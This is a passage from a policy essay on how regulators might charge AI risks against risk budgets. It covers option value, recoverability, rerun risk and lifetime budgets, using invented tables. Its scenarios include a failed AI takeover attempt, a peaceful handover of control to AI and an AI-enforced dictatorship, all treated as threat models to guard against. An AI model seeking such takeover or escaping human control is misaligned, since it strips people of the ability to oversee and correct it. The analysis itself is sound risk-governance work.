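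Suppose an open society could at best reach a future worth 100. It will probably make mistakes, so its expected value is 60, but this would rise to 90 if everyone acted as well as possible. A dictator then takes power. He could free his subjects at any time, but they have only about a 1% chance of ever being free, and life under his regime is worth 1.

| Situation | Best future still possible | Expected value | Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can |
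|---|---|---|---|
| Open society | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Dictatorship | 100 | About 2 | About 90 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If potential means the best possible future, the takeover hardly matters, as in the earlier 1% escape case. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, since a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Greaves compares it to skipping a party and so losing a lifelong relationship with somebody one would have met there. But she adds that one might still meet the same person some other way. (The zero for extinction in the table likewise ignores fanciful ways in which humanity might return.)

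The takeover also does almost no damage if one assumes that humanity will act as well as it can, because the dictator is human and would therefore resign at once. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because people won't follow the best course. Assuming good behavior therefore excludes cases that the definition is supposed to include.

One could assume good behavior only from the dictator's subjects. That is more realistic, but it still assumes that millions of frightened people would coordinate perfectly. Asking how well they are likely to coordinate returns us to the expected-value reading, which Greaves prefers.

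The best-conduct figure is still useful because the gap between 60 and 90 measures how much the open society could gain from better choices, though not how much a catastrophe has destroyed.

### Options that nobody will use well

The dictator's power to resign has almost no value as an option, because he won't use it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises the same problem about human extinction. Some people who fear that the future may contain more suffering than happiness still want to prevent extinction, because later generations could decide to end civilization, whereas nobody could bring back an extinct humanity. The post replies that people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the motivation to make that choice. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, and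 Lukas Gloor, who argues that a world run by careful altruists would already have avoided most bad outcomes.

The deployment example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the officials who decide after the wait have a 70% chance of following the research and otherwise deploy the system regardless. If this chance is the same whatever the research shows, waiting is worth

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51

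This is still better than deploying now. But suppose officials always accept good news and ignore bad news, perhaps because the commercial rivalry that made the system dangerous also makes them reluctant to stop. Their decisions still match the research findings 70% of the time, but they deploy every bad system, so waiting is worth only 30 and the option to learn is worth nothing.

Officials might also find it hard to use an option they legally have. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about American projects that began without a proper environmental study. Breyer argued that administrators are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one that has just begun. A government that had run its ministries with AI for ten years might have the legal right to stop, but by then it would have dismissed its clerks and built its budget around the savings.

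Some options are harmful. One commenter on the forum post notes that keeping options open can include keeping the option of losing control, and calls this "option disvalue". Another remarks that machines determined to fill the universe with paperclips would be no more comforting if they first reflected carefully on whether to make the paperclips green or blue. Sunstein likewise describes a "precommitment value" in giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens.

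The best reply is to value each option by how likely people are to use it well and what would happen if they used it badly. This often lowers the value of survival, but rarely to zero. Gloor himself accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because our descendants will know more than we do.

The objection is also aimed at the claim that survival keeps humanity's options open, but the options account doesn't have to make that claim. People living in a dystopia they can't stop have already lost the options that mattered, so their situation counts as unrecoverable on this account even though they are alive, as critics of the extinction argument would want. Tying oneself to the mast isn't a loss on this account either, provided it closes off only bad futures.

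### Options that close during the wait

People who write about AI often advise keeping options open. *Radical Optionality* assumes that transformative AI may arrive within about fifteen years and will probably do more good than harm, but that nobody knows how best to govern it. Given these assumptions, it calls the case for radical efforts to keep as many options open as possible "overwhelmingly strong".

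This advice doesn't settle whether to wait, because waiting can close options too. In the deployment example, the government should deploy at once if there is more than about a 29% chance that the opportunity to deploy a good system will disappear during the research. If the opportunity would disappear because a careless rival irrevocably deploys its own system, with a 60% chance of being worth −100 and a 40% chance of being worth 100, the threshold falls to about 22%.

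Climate policy has the same structure. Some people have argued for delaying expensive cuts in emissions until scientists know more, because nobody can recover the money spent on them. But waiting lets more greenhouse gases accumulate, and those are hard to remove. Sunstein therefore speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Since both the spending and the harm from warming are irreversible, he compares the two, and he thinks the harm justifies the spending.

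*Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) shows that possible irreversibility can raise or lower the best starting level of a policy. People should start with less of a policy if they may be unable to scale it back later, and with more if they may be unable to expand it. If they may be unable to do either, the best starting level could be higher or lower than if they could adjust the policy later.

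Defenders of the options account can accept all this, because the account applies equally to futures that people lose through action and through delay. A pause in AI development might preserve the option of building safer systems, but it might also mean losing a treatment that would have stopped a pandemic, or letting a dictator take the lead. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, says that it often makes sense to pay to freeze the status quo while new information arrives, but doing nothing won't freeze a status quo that is getting worse.

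### Which futures count

A simple count of possible futures would be useless without a judgment about which differences between them matter. A regime might let people choose among a million designs for the national flag but never let them hold an election. If each design counted as a different future, these people would appear to have more options than people in a free society with only a thousand designs.

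The account therefore needs a standard for which futures are worthwhile, and people disagree about this. Forethought's essay on viatopia, the self-guiding society mentioned earlier, lists several conditions that might help. One is "preserving optionality", so that many different futures remain possible. Others are encouraging people to reflect on their values and designing deliberation so that better arguments win. In the essay, keeping many futures possible seems valuable mainly because it gives people good futures to choose from and time to find out which they are.

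Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages, for instance because scientists often avoid explicit value judgements. She isn't convinced. Somebody has to decide which descriptions pick out the important cases, and someone with different values might choose differently. For example, an assessor who defined a lost option as the loss of democratic elections would do so because she thought elections mattered.

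The options account needs fewer value judgements than a complete ranking of futures. People who disagree about whether humanity should settle other planets can agree that a dictator shouldn't make that decision for everyone forever. As Bostrom argued in 2013, humanity's uncertainty about its ultimate aims is a reason to keep options open.

This reason is weaker if people will never resolve the uncertainty. Suppose the 30% risk in the deployment example concerns ethics instead of engineering. The system will create billions of digital minds, and nobody knows whether their lives would be good or bad for them. Research might settle this, but philosophers might still disagree after a thousand years. If they do, waiting would be worth less than deploying at once, using the example's numbers. This doesn't justify deploying, however, because someone who values creating suffering minds at far below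 −100 might reject the system permanently, with or without further research.

### Losses that close no options

If an AI-designed pathogen killed everyone who spoke a small language, and a fire then destroyed the only library of its literature, the rest of humanity could still recover fully. Apart from being unable to read that literature, nobody would have a much narrower range of later choices. An equally good future would remain within reach, even though a people and its literature were gone.

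*Irreversible Loss* (2022) gives three reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses: people should keep their options open when they are uncertain, they have reason to care about preserving some goods beyond their own lifetimes, and they may have duties to future generations. The last two correspond roughly to Sunstein's idea of irreplaceable loss, and they would still apply if everyone knew exactly what the future held.

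Broadening the account to count "a future in which the language survives" as an option humanity has lost would make every loss a lost option, including Sunstein's afternoon of tennis. The account would then no longer distinguish recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones.

It seems better to accept that the account covers only part of what is bad about a catastrophe. It concerns the future of civilization, and the deaths and the lost poems matter whatever that future is. The separate limit on recoverable disasters proposed earlier would cover the deaths, but it would still leave out the poems if it counted only deaths.

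### Does the account reduce to expected value?

Once the account weights each option by its probability and value, it is, in theory, an ordinary expected value calculation. The OECD quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which says that quasi-option value is the gain from using a better decision procedure, not a separate benefit to add to the others. Someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. In the deployment example, the 60 for waiting and learning already includes the 30 that the option is worth, so adding the 30 again would make waiting seem to be worth 90.

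A person might still value freedom of choice for its own sake. The contented population could dismiss its AI rulers but never does. If the rulers made dismissal impossible, later events could be the same, so the population's expected welfare might not change. Someone who thinks the people have lost something important can include self-government in the value of each future, which lowers the expected value. The options account therefore conflicts with expected welfare here, but not with expected value in Greaves's broad sense.

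In practice the two can differ because people often calculate expected value badly. A government that compared deploying now, worth 40, with never deploying, worth 0, would deploy. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would have left out the option of waiting, worth 60. The OECD says most cost-benefit studies compare immediate commitments in this way and ignore the possibility of postponing the decision.

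The same omission can distort an assessment of how much value a catastrophe has destroyed. Suppose that two disasters each seem to leave a future with an expected value of 50. One installs a comfortable regime that is certain to last. The other leaves survivors with a 50% chance of a full recovery worth 100, and otherwise nothing. If a relief program that uses up 5 units of value could raise that chance to 70%, and somebody would be willing and able to run it, the second future is worth 65. An assessor who predicted the program would have valued that future at 65 from the start, but one who treated the survivors' prospects as fixed would value it at 50 and count both disasters equally against a risk budget.

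## What each account charges to a risk budget

A regulator who must approve or refuse an AI system needs a risk total to compare with a limit. In defining risk, Banerjee and Raju consider the type and severity of the harm, how many people and systems it could affect, and how quickly it could spread, but they don't list recoverability. A regulator could include recoverability by using any of the three accounts to calculate how much risk a system adds to the total, but the choice of account can determine whether a developer may go ahead.

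Suppose a regulator will accept a total charge of at most 0.3% over the next ten years. Analysts identify six ways in which a developer's systems could cause serious harm:

- An AI-designed pandemic kills 10% of humanity.
- AI systems attempt a takeover and fail, after a war that kills 90%.
- People hand control to AI without any deaths, as in the opening example.
- A dictator uses AI to enforce his rule.
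- Humanity goes extinct.
- Somebody copies a dangerous model so widely that nobody can recall it.

The analysts treat these outcomes as mutually exclusive so that they can add up the charges. If a copied model helps someone cause the pandemic within the ten years, they count that future only as a pandemic. The last outcome covers futures in which the copies exist but none of the other five outcomes has happened by the end of the ten years.

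Under the event rule, an outcome that kills more than half of humanity is charged at its full probability, and any other outcome is charged nothing. Under the capacity rule, the charge is the outcome's probability multiplied by 1 − Q, where Q is the probability of recovering from that outcome. The handover also has its own Q here, although Sienicki and Sienicki would count it under r. Under the option rule, the charge is the outcome's probability multiplied by the share of the future's expected value that people would lose.

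All the figures in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Event charge | Q | Capacity charge | Share of future value lost | Option charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic killing 10% | 1% | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Failed takeover killing 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.95 | 0.01% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Bloodless handover to AI | 0.2% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18% | 60% | 0.12% |
| AI-enforced dictatorship | 0.1% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08% | 90% | 0.09% |
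| Extinction | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 | 0.05% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Dangerous model copied beyond recall | 2% | 0 | 0.995 | 0.01% | 3% | 0.06% |
| **Total** | 3.55% | **0.25%** | | **0.331%** | | **0.36%** |
| **Verdict** | | Within budget | | Over budget | | Over budget |

The failed takeover makes up 80% of the event total but about 3% of the capacity total. The handover adds nothing to the event total, but it makes up more than half of the capacity total and a third of the option total.

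The capacity and option totals are close, but they are made up of different charges. The handover's charge is lower under the option rule because people governed by AI would keep some of the future's value, even if they never regained control. The copied model's charge is six times as high under the option rule, because people could rebuild anything it destroyed but could never return to a world in which nobody had it. Its option charge is slightly higher than extinction's because the copied model is 40 times as likely.

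The rules would also give developers different priorities. Halving the probability of the handover would cut the capacity total by 0.09 percentage points and the option total by 0.06, but would leave the event total unchanged. A developer who had to satisfy only the event rule would have no reason to spend money on preventing the handover.

### How one input can change the verdict

The event total depends heavily on the threshold the regulator sets. If the rule covered every outcome that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the pandemic would count and the total would rise to 1.25%. A change in the forecast can matter just as much. If analysts forecast that the failed takeover would kill 49% of people instead of 90%, its charge would drop to zero, although almost four billion people would still die.

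Under the capacity rule, the verdict depends mainly on whether people could reverse the handover. The developer would pass if Q for the handover were above about 0.26. In the earlier example, three independent ways to regain control, each with a 10% chance of success, gave an overall chance of about 27%, which would be just enough to pass. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to tell 10% from 27%.

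The option verdict can change even if everyone agrees on the facts. Someone who cares only about welfare, and expects AI rulers to be benevolent, might think the handover would lose 5% of the future's value instead of 60%. The total would then be 0.25%, which is within the budget. If she thought AI rule would be 10% better than self-government, she would credit the handover with 0.02%, and the developer could use that credit to justify a higher chance of extinction. A regulator should refuse such credits, because people might have no way to end AI rule if she was wrong about it.

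### Counting a loss twice

Analysts often estimate each danger separately, so their categories may overlap. Suppose that in half of the futures with a dictatorship, the dictator eventually loses control to his own AI systems, and the analysts have counted these futures as handovers too. Together, these futures have a probability of 0.05%. Removing them from the handover row would cut its capacity charge by 0.045 percentage points and lower the total to 0.286%, so the developer would pass. Under the option rule, the corrected total would be 0.33%, which is still over the budget.

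The copied model could lead to a similar error, because much of the harm it might do appears elsewhere in the table. If the analysts included in its figure the chance that it leads to extinction within the ten years, they would have to remove those futures from the extinction row.

A cautious regulator could require a developer to pass the capacity and option tests separately. Adding the two charges together would count losses twice, since both rules measure how much of the future people would lose.

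### Rerun risk

The capacity charge for the failed takeover assumes that the danger is over once people have rebuilt. In a draft essay from December 2025, MacAskill argued that recovery could bring it back. If a disaster destroys advanced AI along with much of civilization, the survivors' descendants will probably develop AI again and might not survive the second attempt. He calls this added danger Sisyphus risk, or more plainly, rerun risk.

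In MacAskill's model, each run through the development of advanced AI has a probability p of ending in existential catastrophe. If people avoid that, there is a probability q that a later disaster sets civilization back by a century or more, and they have to start again. Otherwise they reach lasting safety. Let E be the total probability of existential catastrophe over all the runs. After a setback, people face the same total risk as at the beginning, so

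E = p + (1 − p)qE

Solving for E gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, E is 0.1 / 0.91, or about 11%. The possibility of setbacks adds only about one percentage point to the risk people face at the start. But for people who have survived the first run, a setback raises the risk from almost nothing to 11%. On these figures, a disaster that is certain to end in technological recovery should still count toward the risk budget at 11% of its probability.

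For example, suppose the takeover attempt fails after people have otherwise made AI safe, and that its Q of 0.95 covers only the chance of rebuilding. The chance of rebuilding and surviving the rerun is 0.95 × 0.89, or about 0.85. The capacity charge then triples, from 0.01% to 0.03%. This matches the option charge, which uses a 15% loss of value, about what one would expect after including the rerun.

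The pandemic in the opening example set civilization back by about a century. If every such pandemic led to a rerun, its capacity charge would rise much more, from 0.001% to 0.11%, and exceed the dictatorship's. MacAskill finds a similar effect for nuclear war. Ord put the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. If there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that forces a rerun, and the rerun has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the indirect risk adds another 0.5%.

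The timing of the disaster matters too. If it happens before anyone has developed advanced AI, people will face the same danger later instead of sooner, so the setback adds risk only if the delayed attempt is more dangerous than the original would have been.

### Would the second attempt be as dangerous?

Using the same p for every run is reasonable only if survivors lose most of what people had learned about alignment. MacAskill thinks they probably would, unless somebody makes a special effort to preserve it. Solid-state drives can lose data after a few years without power. Much of the practical knowledge exists only in the minds of a small number of researchers, most of whom would probably die in a disaster that killed 99% of people.

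Some commenters on the draft were more optimistic. Files are so easy to copy that survivors could keep moving them to new devices, and the most important ideas might fit into a small book. Survivors would also have a strong economic motive to study the old civilization, since knowing which technologies had worked could make them rich. Even without records, they might rediscover alignment methods while learning to build capable AI, because some techniques serve both purposes.

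Preserving knowledge could also make the rerun worse. If instructions for building powerful AI survived but instructions for controlling it did not, people might reach the dangerous stage sooner and less prepared. The amount of alignment knowledge that survives therefore matters less than how it compares with the surviving knowledge of how to build AI.

Another objection concerns what the 10% risk means. It could mean that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, or that there is a 10% chance that alignment is too hard for anyone to achieve. In the second case, surviving the first run would prove that people can achieve it, and a rerun would add no risk if they could do it again. MacAskill accepts that this lowers rerun risk. But the effect may be small if people are uncertain only about how dangerous each attempt is. For example, if the risk per run is equally likely to be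 2% or 18%, surviving once makes the lower figure more likely, but the expected risk of the next run only falls from 10% to about 9.3%.

The rerun might also be more dangerous than the first run. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that rebuilding gets harder with each collapse, as the easily reached resources run out. A poorer civilization might have less to spend on safety. MacAskill also suspects that present society is handling AI better than a typical one would. If the risk is 5% in the first run and 20% in the rerun, and the chance of a setback is 10%, setbacks add about two percentage points to the total risk.

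AI could make setbacks less likely, because robots are immune to pandemics and a few surviving systems could preserve expertise in almost every field. MacAskill replies that deploying such systems everywhere may take decades, and that rival countries could fight disastrous wars in the meantime.

None of these arguments establishes the 11% figure, but few support a charge of zero. A regulator using the capacity rule should ask whether people would recover and what they would have to do after recovering.

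### Annual and lifetime budgets

The limits for aircraft and nuclear plants described earlier apply per flight-hour or per plant-year, so the allowance renews with each new hour or year. According to Ziosi and colleagues, frontier AI developers more often set capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Many also look at marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. Neither method requires a running total. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, ten models could each add 0.05 percentage points of risk without anyone noticing the total increase of half a percentage point.

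An allowance that renews forever cannot protect against a loss that can happen only once. If a government accepted a 0.3% risk of extinction every year, the total risk would be about 26% over a century and 95% over a thousand years. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, studies a simple model in which every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, and has the same existential risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

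v(1 − r) / r

At 26% per century, the whole future would be worth less than three centuries of human existence.

Ord therefore called for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which each generation would use sparingly because nobody could replenish it (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *What is existential security?*). If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would survive about 100 more centuries on average. If it instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

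Suppose the lifetime budget is 1%, and each century's share is a tenth smaller than the last. The first century's share is then 0.1%. The developer in the table has a capacity total of 0.331%, so in ten years it would use more than the first three centuries' shares combined.

Space agencies once had a lifetime budget for the risk of contaminating other planets. In the 1960s, scientists worried that microbes carried on spacecraft might contaminate Mars before anyone could find out whether it had life of its own. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the international space research committee COSPAR agreed in 1969 on a maximum 1-in-1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of biological exploration. It then gave each spacefaring nation a fraction of that allowance. One early plan assumed 60 landings on Mars, so an equal split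 of the entire allowance would have given each landing about 1 in 60,000.

AI developers would have to share a lifetime budget too. If ten companies each received the full 0.3%, and their risks were independent, society would be accepting a total risk of almost 3%.

A failure belongs in an annual budget if society can repair the damage and be roughly as strong when it faces the same risk again. Ordinary cyberattacks, small disease outbreaks and most accidents fit this description. Extinction, permanent dictatorship and permanent loss of control belong in the lifetime budget, because afterwards there may be nobody able to set next year's limit.

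Many outcomes should count against both budgets. For the pandemic, the 0.001% chance of an unrecoverable loss counts against the lifetime budget, as does any rerun risk. The remaining 0.999% counts against a budget that renews, although perhaps not every year, since a society that had just lost a tenth of its people would be less able to survive another pandemic.

The copied model is harder to classify. Each copy is permanent, so dangerous models accumulate even if none has yet caused a disaster. A 2% chance of a leak each decade means about an 18% chance of at least one in a century. An annual allowance would make sense only if defenses improved quickly enough to make each leaked model harmless before the next one leaked.

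**Objections to a lifetime budget.** A developer who has taken a 0.3% risk of extinction and survived might ask for the 0.3% to be restored to the budget, since everyone now knows that the disaster didn't happen. But a developer could make the same argument after every risk that didn't end in extinction, so if these requests were granted, the budget would never run out.

A more serious objection comes from Thorstad's model. If later generations will face a 20% risk every century whatever people do now, humanity will probably not last long, so avoiding a 0.3% risk today would be worth only about a year and a half of human existence. Thorstad argues that protecting the future has enormous value only if the present danger is brief and the risk then falls very low, and he doubts that it will.

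This weakens the case for a lifetime budget, but a modest chance of lasting safety restores much of it. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, avoiding the 0.3% risk would be worth about three centuries of human existence. Someone who gave that drop only a 10% chance, and otherwise expected a 20% risk every century, would still value avoiding the 0.3% risk at about 31 years.

### When nobody knows Q

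In the table, a small chance that Q is badly wrong can matter more than the best estimate. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that Q for the pandemic is 0.999, but think there is a 10% chance that it is only 0.9. The average is then about 0.989, which raises the capacity charge from 0.001% to 0.011%. The handover's charge is proportionally much less sensitive to Q. Doubling its Q from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the charge only from 0.18% to 0.16%. Estimates of Q close to 1 therefore need especially careful checking, even though they make a disaster look least worrying.

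COSPAR had similar trouble with its budget for Mars. To calculate the risk from a mission, scientists needed the probability that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars, and their estimates between 1964 and 1978 differed by up to ten orders of magnitude. In 1984, COSPAR stopped using contamination probabilities as the central concept of its policy and began sorting missions into categories by destination and type. Some time limits now restart with each mission.

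A regulator who lost confidence in Q could make a similar change and return to the event rule. But the National Academies point out that if contamination risk must stay below a fixed limit, a cleanliness requirement still involves an implicit assumption about whether microbes would grow. Dropping Q would likewise leave assumptions about recovery in place. The event rule gives the same charges as a capacity rule in which Q is 0 for every disaster that kills more than half of humanity and 1 for everything else. Almost any honest estimate of Q would be better than these values, which treat the failed takeover as certainly unrecoverable and the handover as certainly recoverable.

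### Who has to prove that people could recover?

Sienicki and Sienicki expect anyone who claims that a loss is permanent to explain why. But it seems fair to expect a developer who asks for a reduced charge to justify it, rather than to make regulators prove a disaster unrecoverable before charging for it, because failing to prove that a loss is permanent doesn't show that people would recover from it.

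This would resemble a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ideas from established safety engineering to safety cases for frontier AI. It notes that in a standard risk assessment, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe or total disempowerment would make the severity appear infinite. Every system with such a chance would then have the same infinite risk, whether the chance was one in ten or one in a trillion. The capacity and option rules avoid this problem because no outcome can use more of the risk budget than its full probability.

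However, the developer shouldn't choose the standard it has to meet. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that society must set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI through public deliberation, not leave them to engineers or self-certification, and says that no major jurisdiction has yet done so. Developers don't always state their own limits either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer's framework contained no explicit one. The paper recommended that developers state the maximum risk they will accept for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as lives lost or economic damage.

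If every Q were set at zero until developers proved a higher value, the total in the table would be 3.55%, nearly twelve times the budget. This would treat a pandemic that left 90% of people alive as equivalent to extinction. A more workable system would have a public body publish a cautious default Q for each kind of outcome. A developer who wanted a higher value would have to name the means of recovery, show that those means would survive the disaster, and include the risk of a rerun. Outside critics could argue for a lower value.

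For the handover and the dictatorship, the default should be close to zero, because whoever held power might block recovery. Mistaken refusals can also do lasting harm, and a developer should be able to present evidence of it. That evidence is a reason to approve the system despite the risk, but it doesn't show that people could recover.

### The people killed in recoverable disasters

Under the capacity rule, a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people uses as much of the budget as a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction. Many people will find this outrageous, because the victims would lose everything and would take no comfort in other people's descendants rebuilding.

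A defender of the rule can reply that the charge measures the danger to humanity's future and isn't meant to measure the worth of the victims. This is a good reply if another rule protects those people. But if the budget is the only limit, a low charge in effect permits putting them at risk.

The option rule doesn't solve the problem. It charges the pandemic 0.01%, ten times as much, but because the pandemic might damage the long-term future. If civilization were certain to recover completely and avoid a rerun, this rule too would charge almost nothing for the deaths. Adding a weight for each death wouldn't help much, because the number of present deaths would be tiny compared with Bostrom's figure for future lives.

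A comparison with banking helps explain why the two are hard to combine. A bank holds capital to absorb losses, and the same money can cover a bad mortgage or a fraud. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that AI agents create risks for which there is no equivalent of capital, and that one number isn't enough to describe those risks. Assuming that reviewers have no chance to stop the harmful act, they also prove that detection and later repair cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Their numerical examples are illustrative. But when people die, no fund that a developer sets aside can bring them back.

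The alternative is to turn the separate limit suggested earlier into a cap on deaths, with no discount for recovery. Safety engineers already distinguish two ways to set one. A cap can limit *societal risk*, the probability of an event that kills many people, or *individual risk*, one person's chance of dying in a year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces both to the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis.

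The developer in the table does badly on both measures. The chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity is 1.25%, the sum of the probabilities of the pandemic, the failed takeover and extinction. If the regulator capped this at 0.5%, the developer would fail however well the survivors recovered. For individual risk, one multiplies each probability by the proportion of people killed:

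(1% × 0.1) + (0.2% × 0.9) + (0.05% × 1) = 0.33%

This is the average person's chance of being killed over ten years, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. It is more than three times the level at which Britain's nuclear regulator considers a power plant's risk unacceptable. Even if the capacity total were low enough to pass, few governments would knowingly let one company expose the whole public to this risk.

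The event rule is also better suited to a cap on deaths than to judging whether humanity could recover, because it counts deaths. The regulator can therefore apply it to the cap, with a threshold much lower than half of humanity, and use the capacity or option rule for the lifetime budget. Extinction would count towards both limits, but this isn't double counting, because the regulator never adds the two totals together.

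The cap on deaths should renew, unlike the lifetime budget. People born a century from now will have the same claim to protection as people alive today, whatever risks earlier generations took. A fixed allowance of deaths for all of history would eventually run out, and after that any activity with a chance of killing somebody would break the rule.

Separate caps don't settle every conflict. Suppose letting AI run disease surveillance in every country would reduce the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 0.4%, but raise the chance of the handover from 0.2% to 0.25%. The change would prevent 4.8 million expected deaths and add about 0.044 percentage points to the capacity total. If the developer met both caps with or without the change, the regulator could not use them to choose between the two versions. If the developer could meet one cap only by breaking the other, the regulator would have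 to refuse both versions or openly decide which cap to relax.
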